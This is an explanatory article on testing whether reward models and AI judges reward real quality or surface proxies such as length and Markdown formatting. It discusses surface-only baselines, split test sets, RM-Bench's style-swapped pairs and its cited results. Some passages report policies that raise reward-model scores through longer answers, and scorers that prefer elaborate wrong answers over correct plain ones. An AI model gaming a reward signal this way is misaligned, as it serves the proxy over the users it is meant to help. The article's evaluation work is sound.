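# How to test whether a quality model has learned quality or a surface proxy

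## Why ordinary test accuracy cannot show what a quality model learned

A quality model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks answers by how good they are. Developers of language models use quality models to pick the best of several drafts, filter training data, compare rival systems and supply the score that another model is trained to increase. The most common kind is the reward model, which gives each answer a single score. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, and a trained judge is a language model that has learned to grade or compare answers. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) found that research on reward models and research on automatic evaluation metrics are mostly separate, although both tools judge outputs and are prone to spurious correlations.

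Test designers use the word "construct" for what a score is supposed to measure. For a quality model, the construct might be correctness, helpfulness, or the safety of medical advice. The model's only input is text, which has surface features such as length, formatting, wording and tone that can change while the substance stays the same. Good answers are often longer and tidier than bad ones, so a model can rank answers well by relying on these features. A surface proxy is a surface feature that the model rewards because it was correlated with quality in the training data.

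A quality model can score high on a test set and still have learned a surface proxy. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the top reward models agree with the labels 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2, both public benchmarks, but argues that reward modelling remains unsolved.

### How preference pairs train a scorer

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. Someone reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. (In some data sets upvotes or an automatic procedure supply the mark instead.) Training then adjusts the model to shrink the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry and their 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons:

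loss = −log sigmoid( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

Here r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the scores the model gives the two answers, each read together with the prompt. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns the difference z = r(chosen) − r(rejected) into a number from 0 to 1, which the method treats as the probability that a rater would pick the chosen answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so it is small when the probability is high and large when it is low. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

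The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the fit, so a score of 3 means little by itself and a useful test compares answers to the same prompt. The loss also falls whenever the gap grows in favor of the chosen answer, whatever feature of the text caused it to grow.

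Developers then run the model on pairs they held back from training and report its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. This accuracy can mislead because developers usually draw the held-out pairs from the same collection as the training pairs.

### A word counter that scores 80%

Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 80% of a dataset's pairs. A scorer that only counts words will rank 80% of the held-out pairs correctly. A scorer that ranks answers by their content, and is right 80% of the time regardless of length, will have the same held-out accuracy. Their accuracies will differ only when a tester changes how often the better answer is the longer one.

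| Test pairs | Better answer is longer in | Counts words | Reads substance | Weighs both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same source | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Length-balanced | 50% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Reversed | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Better answer always shorter | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The last column describes a scorer that follows length and substance when they agree and chooses effectively at random when they conflict. The column assumes that the two signals err independently. This scorer also gets 80% on the ordinary test, and real quality models probably resemble it more than they resemble a scorer that follows only one signal.

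The 80% lean is invented, and real datasets lean less. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was labeled better in three preference datasets. It was 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (long answers to open questions, judged by people), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogue). Their reward models reached 61.5%, 70% and 80% accuracy on the same datasets, so on WebGPT the trained model beat always choosing the longer answer by only about six points.

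Labels that only slightly favour longer answers can still make a model depend strongly on length. On WebGPT, where the labels favoured length least, the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt averaged 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models learned. Most pairs were hard, and the trained models gave both answers in them almost the same score. The pairs they ranked with confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer was labelled better, and when they were confidently wrong, they had nearly always favoured the longer answer.

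The correlation with length does not by itself show that the model learned a proxy, since a longer answer may contain more. Retraining on length-balanced pairs is a better test. On Stack, the correlation nearly disappeared and accuracy dropped from 70% to 61.9%, which is still well above 50%, so there was something other than length to learn. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above guessing.

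### Why more data from the same source does not help

A larger test set reduces only sampling error. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 test pairs cuts the standard error of the word counter's accuracy from about 1.3 percentage points to about 0.13, but the accuracy stays at 80%.

More training data can make a model rely more on length. In the example, length and substance each point to the better answer 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the scorer with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss gives them equal weight, about 1.39 points each (the logarithm of 0.8/0.2). Its average loss is about 0.37, against 0.50 for a scorer that uses substance alone. Training on unlimited pairs from this source would therefore teach the model to use length, because length does predict the label there. Length would get no weight only if substance always pointed to the better answer.

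When two features almost always agree in the data, a model can learn either one with nearly the same loss. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward they knew. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient. A reward model trained on 52,326 preference pairs ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, yet it had learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the face from the front, where the two agree. A robot trained on the learned score pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it, and succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In a reaching task, the test accuracy was 96.6% and the success rate 10%. The learned scores also ranked the failing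 behaviour above the good behaviour, so the fault lay in the reward model and not the optimiser. These simulations are little evidence of how often this happens with text, but they show that a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on plentiful data and still learn the wrong rule.

Language reward models with similar test accuracy can also prefer different answers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using the same preference data but different random seeds. On a summarisation task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, though some of those answers may have been nearly equal in quality. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward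 models trained on the same data scored the same answers, their scores had an average variance above 4. This is weaker evidence, because models' scores can differ by a constant amount on each prompt, which raises the variance without changing any ranking.

### The same failure in earlier systems

The general name for this problem is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. Shape, the number of white pixels and position would all work, the last because the stars always appeared in the same two corners. The network learned position, but accuracy on test images from the same source could not show this because all three rules would do well on them. For interpreting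 results, the paper adapts a principle from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan that cautions against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains the result well enough.

Researchers had already found this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It got 67% on SNLI, a standard data set, where always guessing the most common label gives 34%. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and their wording and length hinted at the labels. Contradictions contained words like "nobody" and "no", and neutral sentences tended to be long. The study's best model that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the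 items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar patterns in inference data written by language models.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models use one family of shortcuts. In MNLI, another inference data set, they counted 2,158 training examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the premise implies it, against 261 in which the words overlap but the premise does not imply the hypothesis. A model could do well by treating overlap as implication. Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs, and this shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer called the judge". Four models with good scores on MNLI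 mostly got under 10% on that half, where guessing gives 50%.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%. A good result from one training run is therefore weak evidence of how the next run of the same recipe will do.

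### Reading a failed test

Tests can separate a model that learned quality from one that learned a surface proxy by changing either the substance or the surface of an answer and holding the other fixed. An invariance test changes the surface, keeps the substance and checks that the ranking holds. RM-Bench, for instance, varies length and formatting across right and wrong answers. A sensitivity test changes the substance, say by putting a wrong digit into a sum, keeps the surface and checks that the score changes. A quality model needs to pass both, because a scorer that gave every answer the same number would never react to a change of surface but would be useless. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that ignore almost every feature people rely on, a failure they call excessive invariance.

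A failure alone does not show that a model rewards the surface. A model that does so should err mostly toward the answer the surface feature suggests. Models tested on HANS erred this way. They were almost always right where overlap gave the correct label and almost always wrong where it did not.

But the model may also be unable to detect the difference in substance. One of the four models in the HANS study used no information about word order, so it could not distinguish a sentence from its subject-object swap. BERT most likely had the information, since it does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subject from object, yet it still scored 0% on the swaps. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, while the model without word order kept failing wherever order mattered. Similarly, a reward model too weak to check the algebra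 in two solutions may rely on layout instead, which from outside looks like a preference for layout. Better preference data would not help this model, though it would help one that, like BERT, can detect the difference but doesn't use it.

The model may also be brittle. A rewrite can produce text unlike anything in training, and the score may then rise or fall with no consistent pattern. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures accuracy under several kinds of perturbation and warns that models trained against unstable scores learn to exploit them. Scattered errors suggest brittleness, as does a similar failure when the rewrite changes surface features in the opposite direction.

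The test item may also be faulty. The "worse" answer may in fact be better, or a rewrite meant to preserve the meaning may have changed it. Human results suggest that the HANS items are reasonably sound. Linguists who had not seen the set before reached 97% accuracy. Crowd workers reached only 76%, but unlike the models, they erred about equally on both labels. Ordinary test sets have faulty items too. All 100 BERT runs got the same 526 MNLI examples wrong, and some of those labels look mistaken.

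### When length or layout belongs to quality

Not every effect of length is an error. If a user asks for a detailed explanation, a three-line reply is a worse answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that the true correlation between length and preference may not be zero. Whether a surface feature is a proxy depends on what the model is meant to measure and often on the prompt. Length is irrelevant to whether a sum is correct, but a longer reply can be more or less helpful.

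Labelling guidelines sometimes count a surface feature as part of quality. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-labelled data set, tell annotators to choose between two correct answers by picking the one that is significantly clearer or better formatted. A model that prefers the better formatted of two equally correct answers has learned what those annotators were told to do, but it would still be wrong to rank a well-formatted false answer above a plainly formatted true one.

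Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 ratings of chatbot answers by 1,396 people. Length and formatting correlated with ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities the original survey had asked about. But people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more, so part of the length effect seems to be a real preference. Removing all of it can make a model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two methods of suppressing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

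For unclear cases, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) suggests imagining the whole data collection repeated with different labellers and different answer-writing models. The link between factual accuracy and quality should remain, but a link based on length or formatting may not.

If the labels themselves track surface features, a model's agreement with them proves little about whether it has learned quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. A reward model could predict such labels perfectly and still be a poor judge of safety. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show theoretically, in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, that under fairly strong assumptions a diverse group of labellers makes it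 possible to recover the factors that determine quality, but that a spurious factor shared by every labeller cannot be distinguished from a genuine one. Detecting such a factor requires a measure of quality other than the preference labels, such as a clinician's check of the facts.

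## First checks on existing data: surface-only baselines and split test sets

Some checks need only the labelled pairs and the model's scores for them. These checks take very little effort, so it makes sense to run them before any test that requires new text.

These checks require testers to write down, before they see any results, what the score should measure and which surface features might stand in for it. The definition should be narrow enough to settle arguments later. For example, "the final answer is correct" works better than "the answer is good". Testers who have already seen that a model rewards bullet points can easily decide that bullet points were part of helpfulness all along.

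Each suspected feature then needs a measure. Length and layout are easy to measure. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a count of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for length and a yes-or-no flag for lists. It also studied jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Counting words like "may" and "perhaps" is a reasonable start for measuring hedging. Other features need a language model to label them. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which of two answers about an image was more informative, and withheld the image, which helped keep correctness from influencing the label.

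The source of an answer is another surface feature to check. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long answers, many of the chosen answers came from proprietary models and most of the rejected ones from smaller models. A scorer that recognised a model's style might rank many of these pairs correctly without judging their content.

A simple count shows whether a feature could help a model predict the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several open reward models. When only one of the two answers used lists, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

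### Ranking the pairs by surface alone

A surface-only baseline is a rule that ranks the answers in each test pair using only the listed features. The simplest rule picks the longer answer, but testers should also try picking the shorter one. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) ran "longer answer wins" on four public sets of preference pairs, and it did worse than guessing on all of them. The table compares both rules with Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, an open reward model. The figures for "shorter answer wins" are 100 minus those for "longer answer wins", ignoring ties.

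| Test set | Longer answer wins | Shorter answer wins | Skywork | Skywork's margin over the better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 44.1% | 55.9% | 97.6% | 41.7 points |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 41.8% | 58.2% | 95.0% | 36.8 points |
| RM-Bench | 46.8% | 53.2% | 92.3% | 39.1 points |
| JudgeBench | 46.7% | 53.3% | 76.4% | 23.1 points |

A tester can credit no more than the margin to substance from overall accuracy alone. Some of that margin may also come from surface features that the rule leaves out. Still, a preference for longer or shorter answers does not explain Skywork's results here.

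A fairer baseline combines all the listed features. The tester computes the difference between the two answers on each feature, fits a logistic regression on half the pairs to predict the label from those differences, and tests it on the other half. Fitting and testing on the same pairs would make the regression look better than it is.

Another baseline withholds part of the input. Gururangan and colleagues, for example, hid the premise from their classifier. For a quality model, the tester can hide the prompt. Zou and colleagues had six vision-language models judge answers about an image, with and without the image. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. None of the six gained more than three points with the image, and two did slightly better without it.

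A strong surface-only baseline shows that the data allow a shortcut, but a model with the full input may not take it, as *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) cautions. A weak baseline does not prove that the data are clean either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), a classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding one word from the premise raised the score to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis alone could not. A length baseline can miss a shortcut in the same way. If a test were half open questions, where the longer answer was always better, and half sums, where the shorter one was, always choosing the longer answer would score 50%. A rule that also used the type of prompt would score 100%.

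### Splitting by which answer the feature favours

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, the better answer is the longer one in 800 of them, and the model ranks 80% of all pairs correctly. "Longer answer wins" also scores 80%, so the margin is zero. Splitting the pairs by which answer is longer might give this:

| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 800 | 720 | 90% |
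| Better answer is shorter | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

Where length points the wrong way, the model does worse than a coin.

But the model uses more than word count. A scorer that picked the longer answer a fixed share of the time, and otherwise ignored the text, would have two accuracies that add up to 100%. The model's add up to 130%. The scorer from the word-counter example that weighs length and substance equally would produce exactly this table. The margin is still zero because the 80 pairs that the model gets right and the length rule gets wrong cancel the 80 that the model gets wrong and the rule gets right.

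Real gaps are often smaller. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports the split for two ordinary reward models on dialogue data. The chosen answer was longer in 58% of the test pairs. A model built on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 70.1% of all pairs correctly, 80.7% of those where the chosen answer was longer, and 56.9% of those where the rejected answer was longer. The figures for a model built on Gemma2-9B were 66.4%, 80.9% and 47.6%.

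In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy on each part of the split during training on about 15 million pairs of forum answers labelled by votes. Early on, accuracy was 82% where the longer answer had more votes and 57% where the shorter one did. The higher figure then stayed roughly stable, while the lower one rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is more hopeful than the earlier calculation for an idealised scorer, presumably because that scorer's ability to judge substance was fixed, while a large model's improves with training. Even so, the models' choices remained more strongly correlated with length than the votes were.

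A small gap is a good sign only if both accuracies are high. Nandakishore's study focused on CLM, which picks answers by comparing numerical representations of the texts. CLM chose the longer answer in 47.6% of all pairs and in 45.3% of those where the shorter one was better, so length hardly affected it. Quality hardly affected it either, since its accuracy on the four sets ranged from 47.5% to 59.3%. Skywork chose the longer answer about as often overall (48.1%), but in only 8.2% of the pairs where the shorter one was better.

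The smaller subset usually limits how precisely a tester can measure the gap. In the 1,000-pair example, the standard error is 1.1 points for the 800 pairs and 3.5 points for the 200. Finer splits reduce precision further. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports GPT-6's accuracy in five bins of relative length, and on JudgeBench the two extreme bins held four and five pairs. GPT-6 got all nine right, but nine pairs are too few to show much. On RewardBench, where the bins were much larger, GPT-6 scored 90.7% when the rejected answer was less than half as long as the preferred one, 91.7% when it was at least twice as long, and 97.0% when the lengths were similar. Accuracy was lower by about the same amount in both extreme bins, so the pattern looks more like a difference in the questions than a preference for length.

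### Splits proposed by a language model

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used splits on a much larger scale in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Their system takes descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from conference papers, added a tool that retrieves earlier papers, and reached 77% accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs. The prediction target is unusually clear because published experiments had already shown which idea did better. The system could still have relied on an idea's age, length or apparent sophistication.

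They designed three tests by hand. When they split the pairs by whether the newer idea had won, accuracy hardly depended on recency. When they split them by whether the longer description had won, they found a slight bias towards longer descriptions. To test whether the system favoured big names, they added the names of ten famous labs to the losing idea, and they report that the system was resilient to this.

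To find features they had not thought of, Wen and colleagues showed a language model five pairs of ideas at a time, with the ideas their system preferred in one group and the rest in another, and asked how the groups differed. They repeated this 500 times. One hypothesis was that the preferred ideas used more advanced mathematics. The language model then checked whether each hypothesis held for the winning idea compared with the losing one in each pair of the test set. Wen and colleagues dropped hypotheses that fitted fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the pairs, which left 289.

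Averaged over the 289 hypotheses, accuracy was 81.3% where the feature favoured the winning idea and 68.5% elsewhere, a gap of 12.8 points. They flagged a hypothesis if the lower figure fell below 62%. The 34 flagged hypotheses averaged 82.1% and 61.3%, a gap of 20.8 points. The other 255 averaged 81.1% and 69.4%, a gap of 11.7 points.

Wen and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to most of these features, but their results support a more modest claim. Average accuracy stayed well above 50% even on the unfavourable pairs, so no single one of these features is likely to explain most of the system's success. However, the system could count as robust to a feature despite a sizeable accuracy gap, and the average gap for such features was sizeable. The yes-or-no check may have shrunk the gaps by placing pairs that barely differed on a feature among the unfavourable ones. Drawing the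 hypotheses from the system's own choices on the same test set would tend to widen them. Wen and colleagues argue that some of the gap reflects difficulty, since it is harder to recognise a complex idea that fails, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features.

They also fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5-turbo on the same data. It reached only 53.7%, which they take as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut. This is a sensible baseline, though a stronger model may find shortcuts that a weaker one misses.

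### Length in reinforcement learning, 2023

Singhal and colleagues applied baselines and splits to the next stage, in which developers train an answer-writing model, the policy, to raise the reward model's score. Using Llama models with 7 billion parameters, they sorted the policy's answers from before and after training by length into 20-token bins. Length barely varies within a bin, so score gains there must come mostly from something else. These gains made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers.

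On WebGPT and Stack, the old and new answers overlapped little in length, so those shares are less reliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model and found shares of 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack.

They also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

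The policy trained on this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. The policy trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models simulating human raters judged these comparisons, and they may favour length, but that can't fully explain the wins. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty pushed the policy to write more descriptive answers instead of padding them. These are small models from 2023, and Skywork's results suggest that a good recent reward model depends much less on length.

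### Other explanations for a gap

The two sides of a split may differ in topic or difficulty as well as in the feature, which can produce an accuracy gap even when the model ignores the feature. For example, a model that ignores length might rank 90% of pairs correctly on open questions and 60% on maths. If the 800 pairs with a longer better answer contain 700 open questions and 100 maths problems, and the other 200 contain 50 open questions and 150 maths problems, the model will score about 86% on the 800 and 67.5% on the 200, a gap of about 19 points.

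Difficulty can pull accuracy down towards 50% but should not pull it much lower, because a model that can't distinguish two answers should score about 50%. An accuracy of 40% on 200 pairs therefore suggests that the labels are wrong or that a misleading feature influenced the model, though that feature could be something correlated with length rather than length itself. Difficulty alone could explain the Qwen-based model's 56.9%, while the Gemma-based model's 47.6% is borderline.

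It also helps to check whether the model can do the underlying task. When Zou and colleagues split their pairs by informativeness, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points lower where the more informative answer was the rejected one. Such pairs made up only 32% of the benchmark, and when the researchers raised the share to 50%, judges that had scored above 65% fell to around 55%. But the same models often answered the original question correctly when asked it directly, so lack of ability doesn't explain all of the errors.

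Matching partly controls for these confounders. The tester compares only pairs that are alike in other respects, such as two maths problems. In the invented example, this removes the gap entirely. Zou and colleagues equalised the answers' lengths to test whether informativeness only reflected length. GPT-4o's gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 40.6 to 33.7, so length accounted for only part of each gap. But matching on several features at once can leave very few pairs.

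Regression can use all the pairs. Wang and colleagues predicted the human label from the model's scores and four style features together:

P(answer A is better) = sigmoid( αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄ )

D is A's score minus B's. The Z terms are the normalised differences in tokens, lists, headers and bold text, and the regression estimates the weights α and β. A negative weight on length would mean that, among pairs with the same score difference and otherwise similar style, the longer answer is less often the better one, so the model overrates length. A positive weight would mean that the model underrates length relative to the labels. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding the style terms changed little on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators worked under strict quality control. It changed much more on crowd votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and on labels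 from GPT-4.

Matching and regression can adjust only for what the tester has measured, and regression results also depend on the form of equation chosen. Features that usually occur together, such as length and lists, are hard to separate in existing data. For this reason, Bharadwaj and colleagues considered simple correlations insufficient and rewrote answers to change mainly one feature at a time.

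## Swapping length and formatting between right and wrong answers

Testers can write the same right answer and the same wrong answer to a question in several styles, then make new pairs from them. The style changes across these pairs while the question and the error stay the same, so testers don't have to compare different questions.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of this kind, *RM-Bench*, which developers of reward models still use to measure style bias. GPT-4o wrote almost all of its answers, both right and wrong, so that a scorer cannot succeed by recognising a stronger model's style.

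### How RM-Bench makes its pairs

The benchmark covers chat, maths, code and safety, and the wrong answers come about differently in each.

For chat, GPT-4o answers factual questions and then corrupts its own answers. Its instructions include 23 worked examples. In one of them, a sentence about the two cruciate ligaments of the knee gains a third, the "middle cruciate ligament", which doesn't exist. People then check that the original answer is correct and that the error really went in, and they drop the question if either check fails. Of 519 questions, 183 survived. (The paper's table of statistics lists 129, but the published accuracies fit 183.)

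For maths and code, the wrong answers contain GPT-4o's own mistakes rather than inserted ones. GPT-4o attempts each problem several times, and an automatic check compares the result with the known answer or runs the code on test cases. One attempt that passes and one that fails make a pair. This gave 529 pairs in maths and 228 in code.

The safety set has 157 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right answer to these helps the user, and the wrong one is a refusal written by GPT-4o, which was instructed to be over-cautious. For another 284 requests, which are harmful, the right answer is a refusal, and an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B writes the wrong one. The right and wrong safety answers therefore differ in almost everything, so they are much easier to tell apart than two maths solutions that differ by one error.

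GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, the plain-text markup for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o strips out the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarises that to make a short one. Each question ends up with three right answers and three wrong ones. Their average lengths in tokens are:

| Domain | Right: short | Right: detailed | Right: Markdown | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
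|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 | 40 | 406 | 489 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 | 29 | 183 | 438 |
| Maths | 319 | 500 | 720 | 321 | 504 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 | 488 | 623 | 658 |

One chat question is "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but the score fell only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

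If these scores behave like Bradley-Terry scores, they imply a 50.2% chance that a rater would prefer the right answer to the short wrong one, and a 45.5% chance that a rater would prefer it to the longer wrong one. Both are close to even, but adding a few words changed the score much more than getting the fact wrong did. The example was chosen as an illustration, and the model usually did better. It ranked 75.2% of chat pairs correctly when both answers had the same style, but only 38.1% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

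### Reading the 3×3 matrix

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per question. A tester computes the accuracy for each combination across all questions and arranges the results in a grid:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
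| **Right: Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average of the cells below the diagonal, where the right answer is more elaborate, and Hard accuracy is the average of the cells above it, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. For a model that scores long, formatted text higher, the Hard cells contain stress pairs, meaning pairs in which the worse answer has the style that the model scores higher.

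A scorer that responded only to substance would again do equally well in all nine cells. The word counter from the earlier example would score 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and 50% on Normal, apart from the effect of small differences in length within a style. A scorer that always picked the shorter answer would have the Easy and Hard scores reversed. Both would average about 50%, since every style appears equally often on the right and the wrong side. An average well above 50% therefore means the model responds to substance to some extent, but it does not show how strongly the model responds to style, or in which direction.

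### The 2024 results

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, scoring 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It did slightly worse than guessing on Hard, where style favors the wrong answer.

The model's Hard accuracy was about 93% in safety but only 28.4% in maths, 30.7% in code and 33.9% in chat. Without safety, its average would have been 31%.

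The low scores in chat and code probably have different causes. In chat, the model ranked 80.0% of same-style pairs correctly, so it could usually detect the error, but a more elaborate style outweighed it. In code, it ranked only 56.9% of same-style pairs correctly. It could hardly tell working programs from broken ones, so style decided most comparisons.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, doing better when the right answer was the plainer one. It scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. SOLAR is a chat model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an answer-writing model directly on preference pairs and lets testers derive a score from its probabilities. BTRM-Qwen2-7B, a reward model, scored 90.7% on Easy, 69.7% on Normal and 34.5% on Hard. The two models' averages are almost equal, at 64.8% for SOLAR and 64.9% for BTRM-Qwen2-7B, so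 average accuracy does not reveal this difference between them.

On harmful requests, SOLAR ranked the refusal above the harmful answer only 46.7% of the time when the refusal was longer or more formatted, but 95.7% of the time when the styles were swapped. A tester who looked only at Hard accuracy would miss this problem, because the Easy pairs are the difficult ones for a model that favors shorter, plainer answers. In code, SOLAR leaned the other way, scoring 56.0% on Easy and 42.5% on Hard.

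The benchmark's results also suggest that style preferences come from the preference data. Liu, Yao and colleagues scored several DPO models that share a starting model, Tulu 2 13B, but learned from different preference data. The one trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 63.0% on Normal and 69.6% on Hard. The one trained on Nectar, another preference dataset, scored 64.3% on Normal and 25.4% on Hard. The two models had nearly the same ability on matched pairs but opposite style preferences.

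### How much style weighed against correctness

The three accuracies allow a rough estimate of how strongly style and correctness each affect a model's scores. The calculation below is not in the RM-Bench paper.

Call the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's score the margin. Suppose correctness raises the margin by an average of c, and a more elaborate style raises the score of whichever answer has it by s. Everything else that affects the margin is noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and its standard deviation serves as the unit. Then

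Easy = Φ(c + s)

Normal = Φ(c)

Hard = Φ(c − s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Working backwards from 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% gives 1.23, 0.67 and −0.09. So c is 0.67. Style added 0.56 on the Easy side and took away 0.75 on the Hard side, about 0.66 on average. For this model, having the more elaborate style was worth about as much as being right.

The same calculation for each domain gives a less even picture:

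| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (c) | Style (s) | s ÷ c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 0.84 | 1.02 | 1.2 |
| Maths | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 0.41 | 0.86 | 2.1 |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 0.17 | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 1.77 | 0.24 | 0.1 |

The ratio for code is very uncertain because c is close to zero there, but style clearly outweighed correctness in both maths and code.

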